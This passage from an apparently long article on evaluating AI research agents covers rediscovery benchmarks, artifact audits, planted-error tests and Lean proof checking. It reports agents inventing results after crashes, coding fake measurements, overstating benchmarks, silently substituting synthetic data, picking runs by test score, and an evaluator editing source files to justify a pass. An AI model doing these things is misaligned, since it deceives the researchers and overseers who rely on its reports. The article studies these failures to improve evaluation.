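Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on each one, but with only 43 projects, those final differences were not significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not whether the human ideas were better.

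The fall is partly explained by the fact that reviewers of a proposal often assume the method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see whether it did. Six of the AI ideas also went without a planned evaluation by human raters because it would have cost too much, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

The fall in novelty scores is more surprising, because the core methods had not changed. The human ideas kept their scores even though the field had moved on between the two sets of reviews, so the first reviewers were probably responding partly to how exciting the AI proposals sounded. An expert rating of an untested idea is therefore weak evidence for a tick under hypothesis generation, especially if no one has checked whether the idea appears in earlier work.

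All the ideas in both studies were about how to prompt language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old. The ratings shouldn't be used to describe current agents, but the experiment is well worth repeating with current ones.

### Literature withheld by date

Evaluators can avoid some of this subjectivity by giving an agent only the literature published before a certain date and comparing its ideas with later papers. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used a cutoff of June 2023 and compared ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. A system that searched the earlier literature produced 100 ideas, of which 81% resembled at least one later paper. When the same model was given only the name of a topic, 42% of its ideas did. An LLM judge rated the two sets almost equally for overall quality, at 7.44 and 7.40.

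Among the ideas from the system with search, those that the judge rated more novel tended to score lower against the later papers (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that such judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. This may be right, but even a perfect judge of novelty might produce a negative correlation, because a very original idea is less likely to resemble what other researchers were about to publish. Jiang acknowledges that the method favours conformity and that a good idea may not have been tried within 30 months.

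The method can also overrate the agent if its model was trained on the later papers. Jiang's model had training data up to December 2023, six months after the cutoff, so that data could have included some of the papers the model seemed to anticipate. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that limiting what an agent can search doesn't remove what its model learned in training.

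It's hard to rule out such knowledge by questioning the model. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models about ten later papers each, and none recognised any. But zero out of ten is compatible with a true recognition rate as high as 26%, and a model might have absorbed a method without being able to name the paper. Liu and colleagues used a safer design, in which the disguised papers appeared after the judging model's training data ended, but they will need new papers for each new generation of models.

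### Supplied hypotheses and rediscovery benchmarks

An agent shouldn't get a tick for a hypothesis that a person wrote, because the tick would credit the agent with choosing what to test. Nor should it get one if the task description implies the hypothesis. An agent told to "test whether stopping training early saves energy" has almost nothing left to generate, but it would have a good deal to generate if told to "find ways to save energy".

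Hints can also be accidental. In one of Fujimura's development runs, seven of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, all closely related to the limits the instructions had placed on the run itself.

An evaluator can check whether the task description hints at the hypothesis by giving only that description to the same model several times. If the model keeps producing the agent's hypothesis, the agent's research probably added little. Jiang's 42% is a baseline of this kind, so a system that matched 45% of later papers would deserve little credit for its literature search.

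Benchmarks based on rediscovery have to supply part of the question, since otherwise the agent might investigate something else. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a research question from a published paper, along with the datasets and evaluation criteria, but not the experimental design or the conclusion. In one task, the question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The agent has to discover that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or the end.

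The agent is given a question that already specifies which variable to change and which outcome to measure. A good score is therefore evidence of planning and experimentation, and the stage-coverage table should mark hypothesis generation as "question supplied".

Wang and colleagues break the agent's conclusion and the published one into separate claims and compare them. Precision here is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found, and the F1 score combines the two:

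F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100 over 30 tasks. Most of these runs date from August 2025, and current agents would probably do much better.

The agents made planning errors in a task on racial bias in medical predictions. The original researchers removed every indication of race from the patients' notes and then added back a single label, so that only the label could explain a change in the prediction. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, and two of the four agents scored zero.

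An agent that finds something true but different from the published result loses points. This seems to have been rare, because at most 11% of each agent's incorrect claims were plausible alternatives.

A more serious worry is that the model has memorized the answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that repeating an answer from the training data is not discovery. Wang and colleagues compared tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff and found no consistent advantage for the older ones, but the groups were small. One agent using GPT-5 scored 44.5 on medium-difficulty tasks from seven older papers and 23.1 on those from six newer ones, but it scored higher on the newer papers for hard tasks. FIRE-Bench also requires agents to run an experiment, which makes recall alone less useful, although a model that has memorized the conclusion may still use it to choose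 the experiment.

*Reconstruction* (2026) comes closer to testing hypothesis generation because it withholds the question too. The model sees only the earlier works that a paper cites and has to propose the paper's idea. An LLM judge then decides whether the proposal matches. The references still give the model some help because they were chosen with the idea already in mind. An agent starting from a topic has to work out which papers belong together.

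## Testing whether the experiments were run as planned

An agent can write a tidy results file without running the planned experiment. To check whether the experiment ran, an evaluator has to follow the work from the plan to the final numbers.

### The audit step by step

Suppose Cedar, the invented system from earlier, plans to compare a new training method with two existing ones (the baselines) on three datasets, using five random seeds each time. That makes 45 runs. An auditor can check them in four steps:

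| Step | What it catches | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the plan with the code | Missing baselines; a method that differs from the planned one | The code includes only one baseline, so it can produce at most 30 runs |
| Compare the code with the logs | Code that never ran; runs on less data or with other settings | The logs show 30 runs, 8 of which crashed |
| Compare the logs with the result files | Numbers that no run produced; finished runs left out | The file lists 30 accuracies, so 8 have no run behind them |
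| Rerun the code | Results that depend on luck, missing files or unrecorded changes | The new method leads by 0.4 points, not 2.1 |

The first three steps only require reading, while a full rerun can cost as much as the original experiment. An auditor with a small budget can rerun the main comparison and a random sample of the rest. Tracing the manuscript's numbers back to the result files is a separate check.

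A rerun can reproduce a paper's numbers even when the code doesn't match the paper, so the two need to be compared as well. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They could audit only 96, mostly because the others lacked a dataset or a trained model. Thirty-three of the 96 reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of those had code that was inconsistent with the paper. The remaining 25 passed both checks, which is 26% of the auditable repositories and 13% of the full set.

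The four steps can also miss a flaw in the experiment itself. If the code trains a model on the test data, the plan, logs, result files and rerun may all agree, but the result will still be worthless. Shen and colleagues found this kind of leak in seven repositories, so the auditor also has to check whether the code runs a fair test.

### ResearchArena

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared 117 agent-written papers with the files behind them. They used ResearchArena, a May 2026 test of three coding agents. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on K2.5. Each agent wrote 39 papers, three on each of 13 computer-science topics ranging from compiler optimisation to computer vision. The agents had instructions to leave a note explaining any step they couldn't run and to report negative results honestly.

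For the manuscript-only review, Zhang and colleagues used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a program that reads a paper and scores it from 0 to 10. They also gave it 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected, and weighted the average scores of the two groups by the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%.

In the artifact-aware review, all three agents reviewed every paper, for 351 reviews in total. They could read the code, logs and result files but not change them. Their instructions required them to compare every number in the paper's tables with the result files and to check that the logs showed real training runs. Finally, two of the researchers together inspected each paper, its artifacts and its reviews.

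| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript-only score | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Artifact-aware score | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers with plans not carried out | 18% | 21% | 33% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's average score was 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 for human submissions. All three agents scored lower once the reviewers could also see the artifacts. Some of the "fabricated" references are real works cited with the wrong authors or other details, so those rates overstate how many references were entirely made up.

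Zhang and colleagues sorted the experimental problems into three failure modes. The most serious is fabricated results, where the numbers or settings in the paper contradict the files. The program behind one Kimi Code paper on adapting image models contained preset benchmark figures and generated each "measurement" by picking random values close to them. A Claude Code paper on compilers reported 87 benchmarks when the files covered only 20.

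Underpowered experiments were actually run but are too small to answer the question, such as those that use a single small dataset, or one random seed where chance matters. Codex often ran studies like this and labelled many of them as pilots. It also planned fewer experiments, with an average of 5.7 per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code. This helps to explain Codex's low fabrication rate, since an agent that attempts less has fewer missing results to make up.

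In the third failure mode, the agent doesn't carry out its plan. It may name a baseline that never appears in the code, or plan an ablation (a test that removes one component to see whether it matters) and never run it. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but took only 4.1 hours per paper, while Claude Code took 13. The failure modes can overlap, so their rates shouldn't be added.

More computing power didn't raise Codex's score. Zhang and colleagues repeated the eight topics that needed graphics processors, this time giving Codex eight faster processors instead of one, and its average artifact-aware score fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

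They conclude that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. The highest average score from the artifact-aware reviewers was 6.00, and their instructions set acceptance at 8. That threshold is demanding, since human reviewers gave the accepted ICLR papers an average of only 6.54. The contradictions that people found in the files are better evidence against the papers than their scores below 8.

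### How far to trust the reviews

The fall in scores doesn't show how much the artifacts mattered, because the reviewers changed too. Codex gave the 117 papers an average of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave them 5.69, a difference more than three times the largest fall between the two kinds of review. Having the same three agents also review the manuscripts without the artifacts would have isolated the artifacts' effect. The human submissions also didn't go through artifact-aware review, so there is no human score to compare with Claude Code's 4.60.

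Access to a paper's artifacts helps only if reviewers check them. A Kimi Code paper on privacy scored 5.30 on the manuscript alone, close to the average for rejected human papers, and zero from all three artifact-aware reviewers. But the compiler paper that overstated its benchmarks averaged 5.33 from those reviewers, one of the highest scores in the study, even though they had been told to reject any paper whose numbers contradicted its files.

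The manuscript-only reviewer also barely separated good human papers from bad ones:

| 2025 ICLR papers | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6.54 | 5.59 |
| Rejected | 5.02 | 5.34 |
| Difference | 1.52 | 0.25 |

Given how widely the automated scores varied, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that the automated reviews recommended accepting 52% of the rejected papers. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, because the human scores helped to decide which papers were accepted. Still, matching the human average on such a weak test is little evidence that an agent's research is as good as a person's.

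### Invented results after a crash

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. The benchmark has 201 tasks, but the paper tested experimentation on only ten, and the agent produced such results in eight. That is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The agent was Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

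The logs show that when a program crashed or a software package was missing, the agent often generated synthetic results and carried on as if the experiment had worked. It did this even when its instructions explicitly prohibited fabrication. Human reviewers noticed some of the fabricated results because they were implausible, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. The LLM judge caught more cases because it could also read the code and logs.

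The judge's quality scores are less reliable than these findings. The judge averages scores from two models, which can differ widely. For one set of ten papers, the first model's average score was 2.20 out of 10 and the second's was 5.70. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between how much the judge disagreed with people and how much people disagreed with each other, but *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove the judge and the people are equivalent. The fabrication finding has better support because human annotators checked the evidence in a follow-up analysis. They confirmed faked results in more than half of the tasks, both for the benchmark's own agent and for the later version of The AI Scientist running on o4-mini.

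The 80% figure shouldn't be used for current agents. ResearchArena tested models about a year newer and found rates from 5% to 77%, although it used different tasks and a broader definition. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, reports that the four most common failures become rarer with stronger agents. But Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond fabrication* that only 21 of 135 submissions passed the integrity audit in a 2026 benchmark of nine agents, though most of the unsupported numbers they traced were real ones attached to the wrong experiment.

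### Errors hidden in the choice of data and runs

An agent can run every experiment and still mislead readers by choosing easy data or reporting only its best run. In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and the later version of The AI Scientist, which used o3-mini to write its code, for both problems. They invented a task in which a program sorts sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so neither system could have seen the answers in training.

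| Possible error | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Pick 4 of 20 datasets, with the best known scores shown | Picked the first four listed in 82% of selections | Made 47% of its picks from the easiest of five levels |
| Training on test data | Flip 20% or 30% of the test labels | None found, but 2 of 20 runs used partial or invented data | None found, but 5 of 20 runs used partial or invented data |
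| Choosing a flattering measure | Offer two equally valid measures, one of which looks worse | Choice depended on the order in which they were listed | Often reported a different measure |
| Choosing runs by test score | Reverse the test scores of five finished experiments | Picked the one ranked last in training 10% of the time, up from 1% | Picked the one ranked last in training 49% of the time, up from 0% |

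If 20% of the test labels have been flipped, a program that has learned the rule perfectly will score about 80%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or synthetic set, not because it had used the test labels. The papers didn't always disclose this. Comparing the code with the plan would catch the substitution.

The last test checks whether a system uses test scores to choose among its experiments. Researchers set test data aside for a final check, because a system that tries many methods and keeps the one with the best test score will tend to keep a lucky one. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist then chose that experiment almost half the time. An auditor can detect this selection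 only if the logs include the rejected runs.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs and code help in detecting the four errors. They tested an LLM classifier on sets of projects, half with the error and half without. Its accuracy was 51% from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% with the logs and code. The biggest gain was in detecting training on test data, from 46% to 80%. Luo and colleagues had planted many of those errors by editing the code and logs, so some of the papers may have contained no clue, which would exaggerate the benefit.

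The classifier also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given error, it would correctly flag about 78 of 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270. When Shen and colleagues adapted the method to their 96 AutoSOTA repositories, it flagged 94 of them, as inferred from their figures, although only 28 had inconsistencies between the paper and the code. Their own tool classified about 78% of the repositories correctly, but labeling every repository consistent would have been correct for about 71%.

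Newer auditing programs still make many mistakes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a November 2026 test on scientific code in which one program flagged 62% of the defective items and 20% of the correct ones. Some of the code labeled defective may have been correct, because the benchmark's tests contain errors. For now, an automated flag is a good reason for a person to look at the files but a poor basis for rejecting a paper.

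### What running the code adds

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues tested an evaluator that runs the code as well as reading it in *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026). They used 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers internally. Agents produced 20 of the projects, ten replicating published work and ten answering open questions. People wrote the remaining ten.

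The evaluator, built on Claude Code, compares the plan with the code, reruns the experiments and checks whether the findings hold for new models or data. Human experts applied the same checklists. The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and reported 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the judgments. Agreement fell to about 45% for versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, partly because these versions tended to mark work as failing when they couldn't check it.

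In one project, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human expert didn't notice. The shortcut made the result look worse, so it was probably carelessness rather than an attempt to impress.

The 51 extra problems may overstate the evaluator's ability. The evaluator examined each project three times and recorded a failure if any attempt found one, while only one expert examined each project. The experts were also among the paper's authors. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

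More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and human-written projects had problems too. One lacked the code for some of its published analyses, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open. A high failure rate for agents is therefore hard to interpret without the failure rate for human work on the same checks.

Reruns are becoming easier to automate. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the evaluator usually took less than 30 minutes for agents' projects and about an hour for human ones. According to *RECLAIM*, recent models have nearly reached the top score on CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning released code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a process in which authors list the command that produces each result, and an agent runs each command and compares the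 output with the paper.

### Stopped and negative experiments

An experiment is complete when it produces measurements that answer the planned question, even if the answer is that the new method is no better.

| What happened | Completed? | Can it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment ran as planned and found no improvement | Yes | Yes, if it was large enough to detect the improvement the plan predicted |
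| The agent stopped early under a rule written beforehand | Yes | Yes, if the rule was sound |
| The main comparison ran, but the agent skipped a side experiment and explained why | Yes, with the omission noted | Only if the standard didn't require that experiment |
| The main comparison crashed, and the agent reported it | No | No |
| The main comparison crashed, and the agent invented the results | No | No |

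A small experiment with a negative result can't distinguish a useless method from one that helps modestly, so a pilot with one dataset and one seed can be complete without showing that the idea failed.

Stopping an experiment early requires a rule written in advance, such as "stop if the new method trails by five points after a tenth of the training". Without one, an agent could stop as soon as the results looked good, or abandon a run that was about to disprove its hypothesis.

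An experiment that crashes was attempted but not completed, even if the agent reports the crash honestly. A stage-coverage table should record it as "blocked", not as evidence against the hypothesis. Shen and colleagues make the same distinction in their audit. One repository reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but they could rerun only the final step, which gave 30.66. The file that should have contained a trained model was a web page, so they labelled the result "Blocked" instead of "Mismatched".

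The last row of the table shows that a results file doesn't prove an experiment was completed. Kimi Code's program used ready-made benchmark figures, so it ran and produced numbers without measuring anything. An evaluator who checks only that the file exists would count the experiment as complete, but would mark an honest report of a crash as incomplete. Developers who tune their agents to that score could end up rewarding fabrication.

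## Testing whether the agent can reject its own wrong results

A check validates a result only if it can lead the agent to reject that result. An agent can run a check after every experiment and write a paragraph about it, then do what it would have done without the check. Such a check can't stop the agent from accepting a wrong result, so a stage-coverage table shouldn't count it as validation.

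*AutoResearch AI* describes current systems as strong at searching, drafting and coding but much weaker at validation and rejection. One reason may be that most evaluations ask for a finished manuscript, so an agent that rejects its only result has nothing to submit.

An evaluator can first use the run's records to compare what the agent planned to do with each result before the check and what it did afterwards. If the plan never changed in 50 checks, either the check is useless or the agent had no wrong results to catch. The evaluator can't tell which from the records, so she has to give the agent some results that she knows are wrong.

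### Planted errors, null results and new seeds

In a planted-error test, the evaluator makes two copies of each of 20 finished experiments that people have already audited. She plants an error in one copy, such as letting test data into the training set or attributing an accuracy to the wrong dataset. She makes a harmless edit to the other copy so that the agent can't identify the flawed one just by finding a recently changed file. The agent examines each copy in a fresh session and decides whether to keep, revise or reject the result.

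Suppose Cedar, the invented system from earlier, gets these results:

| | Cedar rejects or corrects the result | Cedar keeps the result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 copies with a planted error | 14 catches | 6 misses |
| 20 sound copies | 3 false alarms | 17 correct decisions |

Cedar's miss rate is 30% and its false-alarm rate is 15%. The evaluator needs to report both, because an agent that rejects everything never misses an error. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate gives a useful single figure, here 70 − 15 = 55 points. The figure is zero for an agent that always makes the same decision and about zero for one that guesses. With only 20 bad copies, Cedar's true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88%.

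A rejection should count as a catch only if the agent identifies the planted error. If the agent rejects the copy for another reason, a person should check that reason, since the agent may have found a real mistake that the audit missed.

The evaluator can also use the two rates to estimate the check's effect in practice. If 30% of Cedar's ordinary results are wrong, then out of 1,000 results the check removes 210 of the 300 wrong ones and 105 of the 700 sound ones. Of the 685 that remain, 90 are wrong, or 13%. The loss of 105 sound results is minor if each took ten minutes of computing but serious if each took a month in a laboratory. This estimate assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, so the evaluator should plant mistakes that agents really make.

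A null-result test gives the agent a problem with nothing to find. For example, the evaluator can shuffle the labels in a dataset of labeled images so that they have no relation to the images. If there are ten equally common labels, no method should get much more than 10% right on new data, and any improvement the agent reports is a false discovery. The agent passes by reporting that it found nothing, or by noticing that the labels make no sense. Some datasets should contain a real effect, because otherwise an agent could pass by always reporting that it found nothing.

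This test is good at exposing agents that try many variants and report the best. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a comparison between two equally ineffective methods will produce a "significant" difference 5% of the time. Across 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The evaluator should therefore let the agent run its full search, as it normally would.

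Repeating an experiment with new seeds tests whether the agent will give up a lucky result. Cedar's new training method led by 2.1 points in its own results and 0.4 in the auditor's rerun. Validation depends on how Cedar responds to the second number. Suppose five new seeds give leads of −0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 points. They average 0.4 and are compatible with a true lead anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.5. Cedar should withdraw the claim of 2.1 and report that it can't tell whether the method helps.

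Averaging the original 2.1 with the new leads, to get 0.7, would be a mistake. Cedar singled out the 2.1 because it was high, so including it keeps some of the luck. Withdrawing a lead that stayed near two points with every new seed would be the opposite mistake and should count as a false alarm.

These tests are proposals, not an established benchmark. The closest precedent is Luo and colleagues' test with reversed scores, in which The AI Scientist often failed to reject a result even though its own records contained good reason to doubt it.

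### What each kind of check can catch

| Check | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Luck, if the seeds are new; missing files; unrecorded changes | A mistake in the code, which every rerun repeats |
| Baseline or ablation | A gain that doesn't come from the new idea | A flaw that affects both sides of the comparison |
| Self-review by the same model | Slips, such as a miscopied number | Errors that come from the model's own misunderstanding |
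| Review by another model | Some of those misunderstandings | Errors that both models share |
| Physical measurement | A prediction that is false of the real sample | A mistake in interpreting the measurement |
| Formal proof | A step that doesn't follow from the ones before | A theorem that is not the intended one |

Self-review is the easiest of these checks to run and usually the weakest. Ding and colleagues report that the developers of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones in its own work. Models have improved greatly since then, but an agent that misread a dataset while writing the code may well misread it again during the review. An agent can also criticise its own work without acting on the criticism. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested rated their own drafts as weak, but such a rating counts as validation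 only if the agent changes or withdraws something because of it.

A second model helps to the extent that it misses different errors from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, 9% will get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 30% will when they miss the same ones. An evaluator can measure this overlap by giving both models the same planted errors and counting how many both miss. Even a separate reviewer can be nearly useless, as ResearchArena's manuscript-only reviewer was at telling accepted papers from rejected ones.

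Reruns and baselines are stronger checks because they produce numbers that can show the agent is wrong. Some systems base the final decision on such numbers. Ding and colleagues cite Eureka, in which a language model writes reward code (the code that scores a learning program's behaviour) and the system keeps it only if training measurably improves, however well the model argues for it.

They also point out that the strength of the available checks changes over the course of a project. Code can be run and predictions can be compared with data the agent hasn't seen, but there is no comparable check when the agent is choosing an idea. When it reviews a finished paper, the check is often one language model's opinion of another's work.

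### Nine closed loops

In a closed loop, results decide the next step, so the system always rejects something, even if only the previous version of the experiment. Ding and colleagues count a loop as externally validated only if the decision to revise the next hypothesis depends on a physical measurement or an independent checker. The system's own score doesn't count. As described earlier, they found that of nine closed-loop systems, seven have mechanical loops, one has a loop that its developers merely assert, and one meets this rule.

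The mechanical group includes both versions of The AI Scientist. Its loops respond to internal measures, benchmark scores, task success or an automated reviewer. They can reject an experiment that lowers the score, but they tend to keep errors that raise it. If an experiment accidentally trains a model on the test data, the model's accuracy goes up and the loop builds on that experiment. A planted-error test for a mechanical loop should therefore include many errors that make the results look better.

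Claw AI Lab asserts that it has a loop, but its released material doesn't show how results feed back into the next step. CAMEO, the materials platform from 2020, has an externally validated loop. It uses Bayesian active learning, a method that keeps a statistical model of what is being studied and chooses the next experiment based on what is still unknown. Each physical measurement updates the model, which changes the choice of the next experiment. CAMEO can't improve its results by giving itself a better score, because the measurements come from the material.

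ChatBattery and MASTER come close. The table shows where they differ from CAMEO.

| System | Outside evidence | When it arrives | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | Physical measurement | During the loop | The next experiment |
| ChatBattery | Laboratory synthesis | After the system has nominated a final candidate | Whether the candidate stands |
| MASTER | A human expert's assessment | After the run | Whether people accept the result |

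ChatBattery's laboratory work confirms a final candidate but doesn't influence the earlier steps. MASTER, another materials system, uses a computed measure of success to improve its candidates, and no physical result affects its next hypothesis.

The rule makes sense for a column headed "closed loop", but it is too strict for one headed "validation". A failed synthesis would have ruled out ChatBattery's candidate, so the laboratory work could have shown the candidate to be wrong. That is enough for a validation tick, provided the entry also states who did the work. MASTER's expert could reject a result too, but that is a human check and can't count as unaided. The rule would also penalise whole fields in which experiments are slow. A battery that takes months to age can't be measured in every cycle of a fast program, and one test at the end may be the best check available.

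In one respect, the rule seems stricter as written than as applied. It refers to revising a hypothesis, but Ding and colleagues accept CAMEO because it uses measurements to choose its next *experiment*. Their short table credits it with experimental design, execution and closed-loop iteration, but not with generating hypotheses. A reader who applied the exact wording to CAMEO might conclude that none of the nine systems qualifies.

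According to the audit, people were involved in choosing CAMEO's topic and in each step, so its label also doesn't mean that it worked unaided. The audit records no released artifacts, which makes CAMEO one of the hardest loops in the sample for an outsider to inspect, even though it is the only one with outside evidence.

Ding and colleagues conclude that none of the systems they sampled from the era of language-model agents has an externally validated loop. They limit this conclusion to their sample, which matters because their rule accepts validation by an independent checker as well as by a measurement. An agent that revises a proof each time a proof checker rejects it would seem to qualify. They discuss such agents as background, but none of the nine loops works this way.

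### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics offers the strongest case for validation without human help. In the programming language Lean, a theorem and its proof are both written as code, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. This check doesn't require an LLM judge, a pass mark or a second reviewer.

The largest example so far is a set of manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, all produced by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that they cover 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, fully solved 63% of the 372, and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted, which is impressive for open questions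 in mathematics.

People had little opportunity to intervene. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A coverage table should still mark hypothesis generation as "problem supplied". OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results, as Leech and colleagues note, so outsiders can't check the other prompts for hints.

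About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. One of these papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's carefully checked library. A mathematician can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof. Leech and colleagues also link to a separate replication of the check.

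The checker doesn't verify that the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would pass. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If an agent accidentally restricts its theorem to numbers that are both odd and even, the proof will pass because no such numbers exist.

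Some statements are too long to check at a glance. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter take up around 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the ones for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. This is good evidence against random slips, but weaker evidence against errors that make a theorem easier to prove.

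The formal code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code and estimates that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a table that gave every paper with Lean code a tick for validation would be wrong about roughly one in eight. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A month later, Xena reported that many of these checks had still not been done, though its author had no reason to expect failures.

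Somebody also has to run the checker. Xena describes its author's failed attempt to compile the 13 million lines of Lean code that Anthropic produced for Fermat's Last Theorem. The computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided. Lean itself can also have faults, and at least one past bug could have let a false proof through. These problems are much less worrying than those with a reviewer that gives a paper a score such as 5 out of 10.

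### The withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The model had kept a wrong result and built on it twice. Errors often carry over into later results in this way, so an evaluator who plants an error in one result should also check whether the agent withdraws everything that depends on it.

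None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that formal checking works. The three withdrawals come from a single error, and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code, so even if Lean made no difference, the error had a better-than-even chance of turning up in a paper without it. A better reason to trust Lean is that a proof won't compile if it has a sign error that breaks the argument.

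Three withdrawals out of 722 also don't give an error rate for the release, because people need time to read hundreds of difficult papers. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more that needed repairs, and they describe such repairs as normal in advanced mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

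We could learn even more about the model's ability to reject its own work from the roughly 3,600 problems that produced no published result. If the model reported that it had failed on most of them, it is good at recognising its own wrong proofs. But it may have produced thousands of confident but faulty proofs that something else filtered out, in which case the filter caught the errors. OpenAI deserves praise for disclosing how many problems the model tried, but that number alone doesn't show which of these happened.

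### The A-Lab dispute

Outside mathematics, a system can misinterpret a measurement even when its instruments work perfectly. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory described in 2023, made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned its phase identification, the step that works out which crystalline substances a sample contains. Ding and colleagues conclude from this that "success" in such a laboratory depends on trustworthy characterisation of what it made.

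Laboratories often identify crystals by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter from a sample and produce a pattern of peaks. Software compares this pattern with those expected from different compounds. Suppose a robot is trying to make a new compound and records 12 peaks. The new compound would explain 11 of them, while a mixture of two known compounds would explain all 12. Software that tests only how well the new compound fits will report a success. Repeating the experiment won't reveal the error, because the same mixture will give the same pattern and the software will report a success again.

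An evaluator could adapt the planted-error test to this step by giving the software patterns from known compounds that resemble the target, mixed with genuine examples of the target if any exist, and counting how often it reports a success that didn't happen. Patterns from the unreacted ingredients would serve as the null result. These tests need no new robot runs, so they take few resources compared with the experiments themselves.

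Doubts about phase identification at a laboratory like A-Lab don't undermine its tick for experimentation, because the robots did make and measure the samples. Its tick for validation depends on whether the analysis could have concluded that a sample was not the intended compound. Misidentification can also affect a loop like CAMEO's, where measurements guide every step, because the system will plan its next experiment around a substance that isn't there.

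## Testing whether the report matches the work

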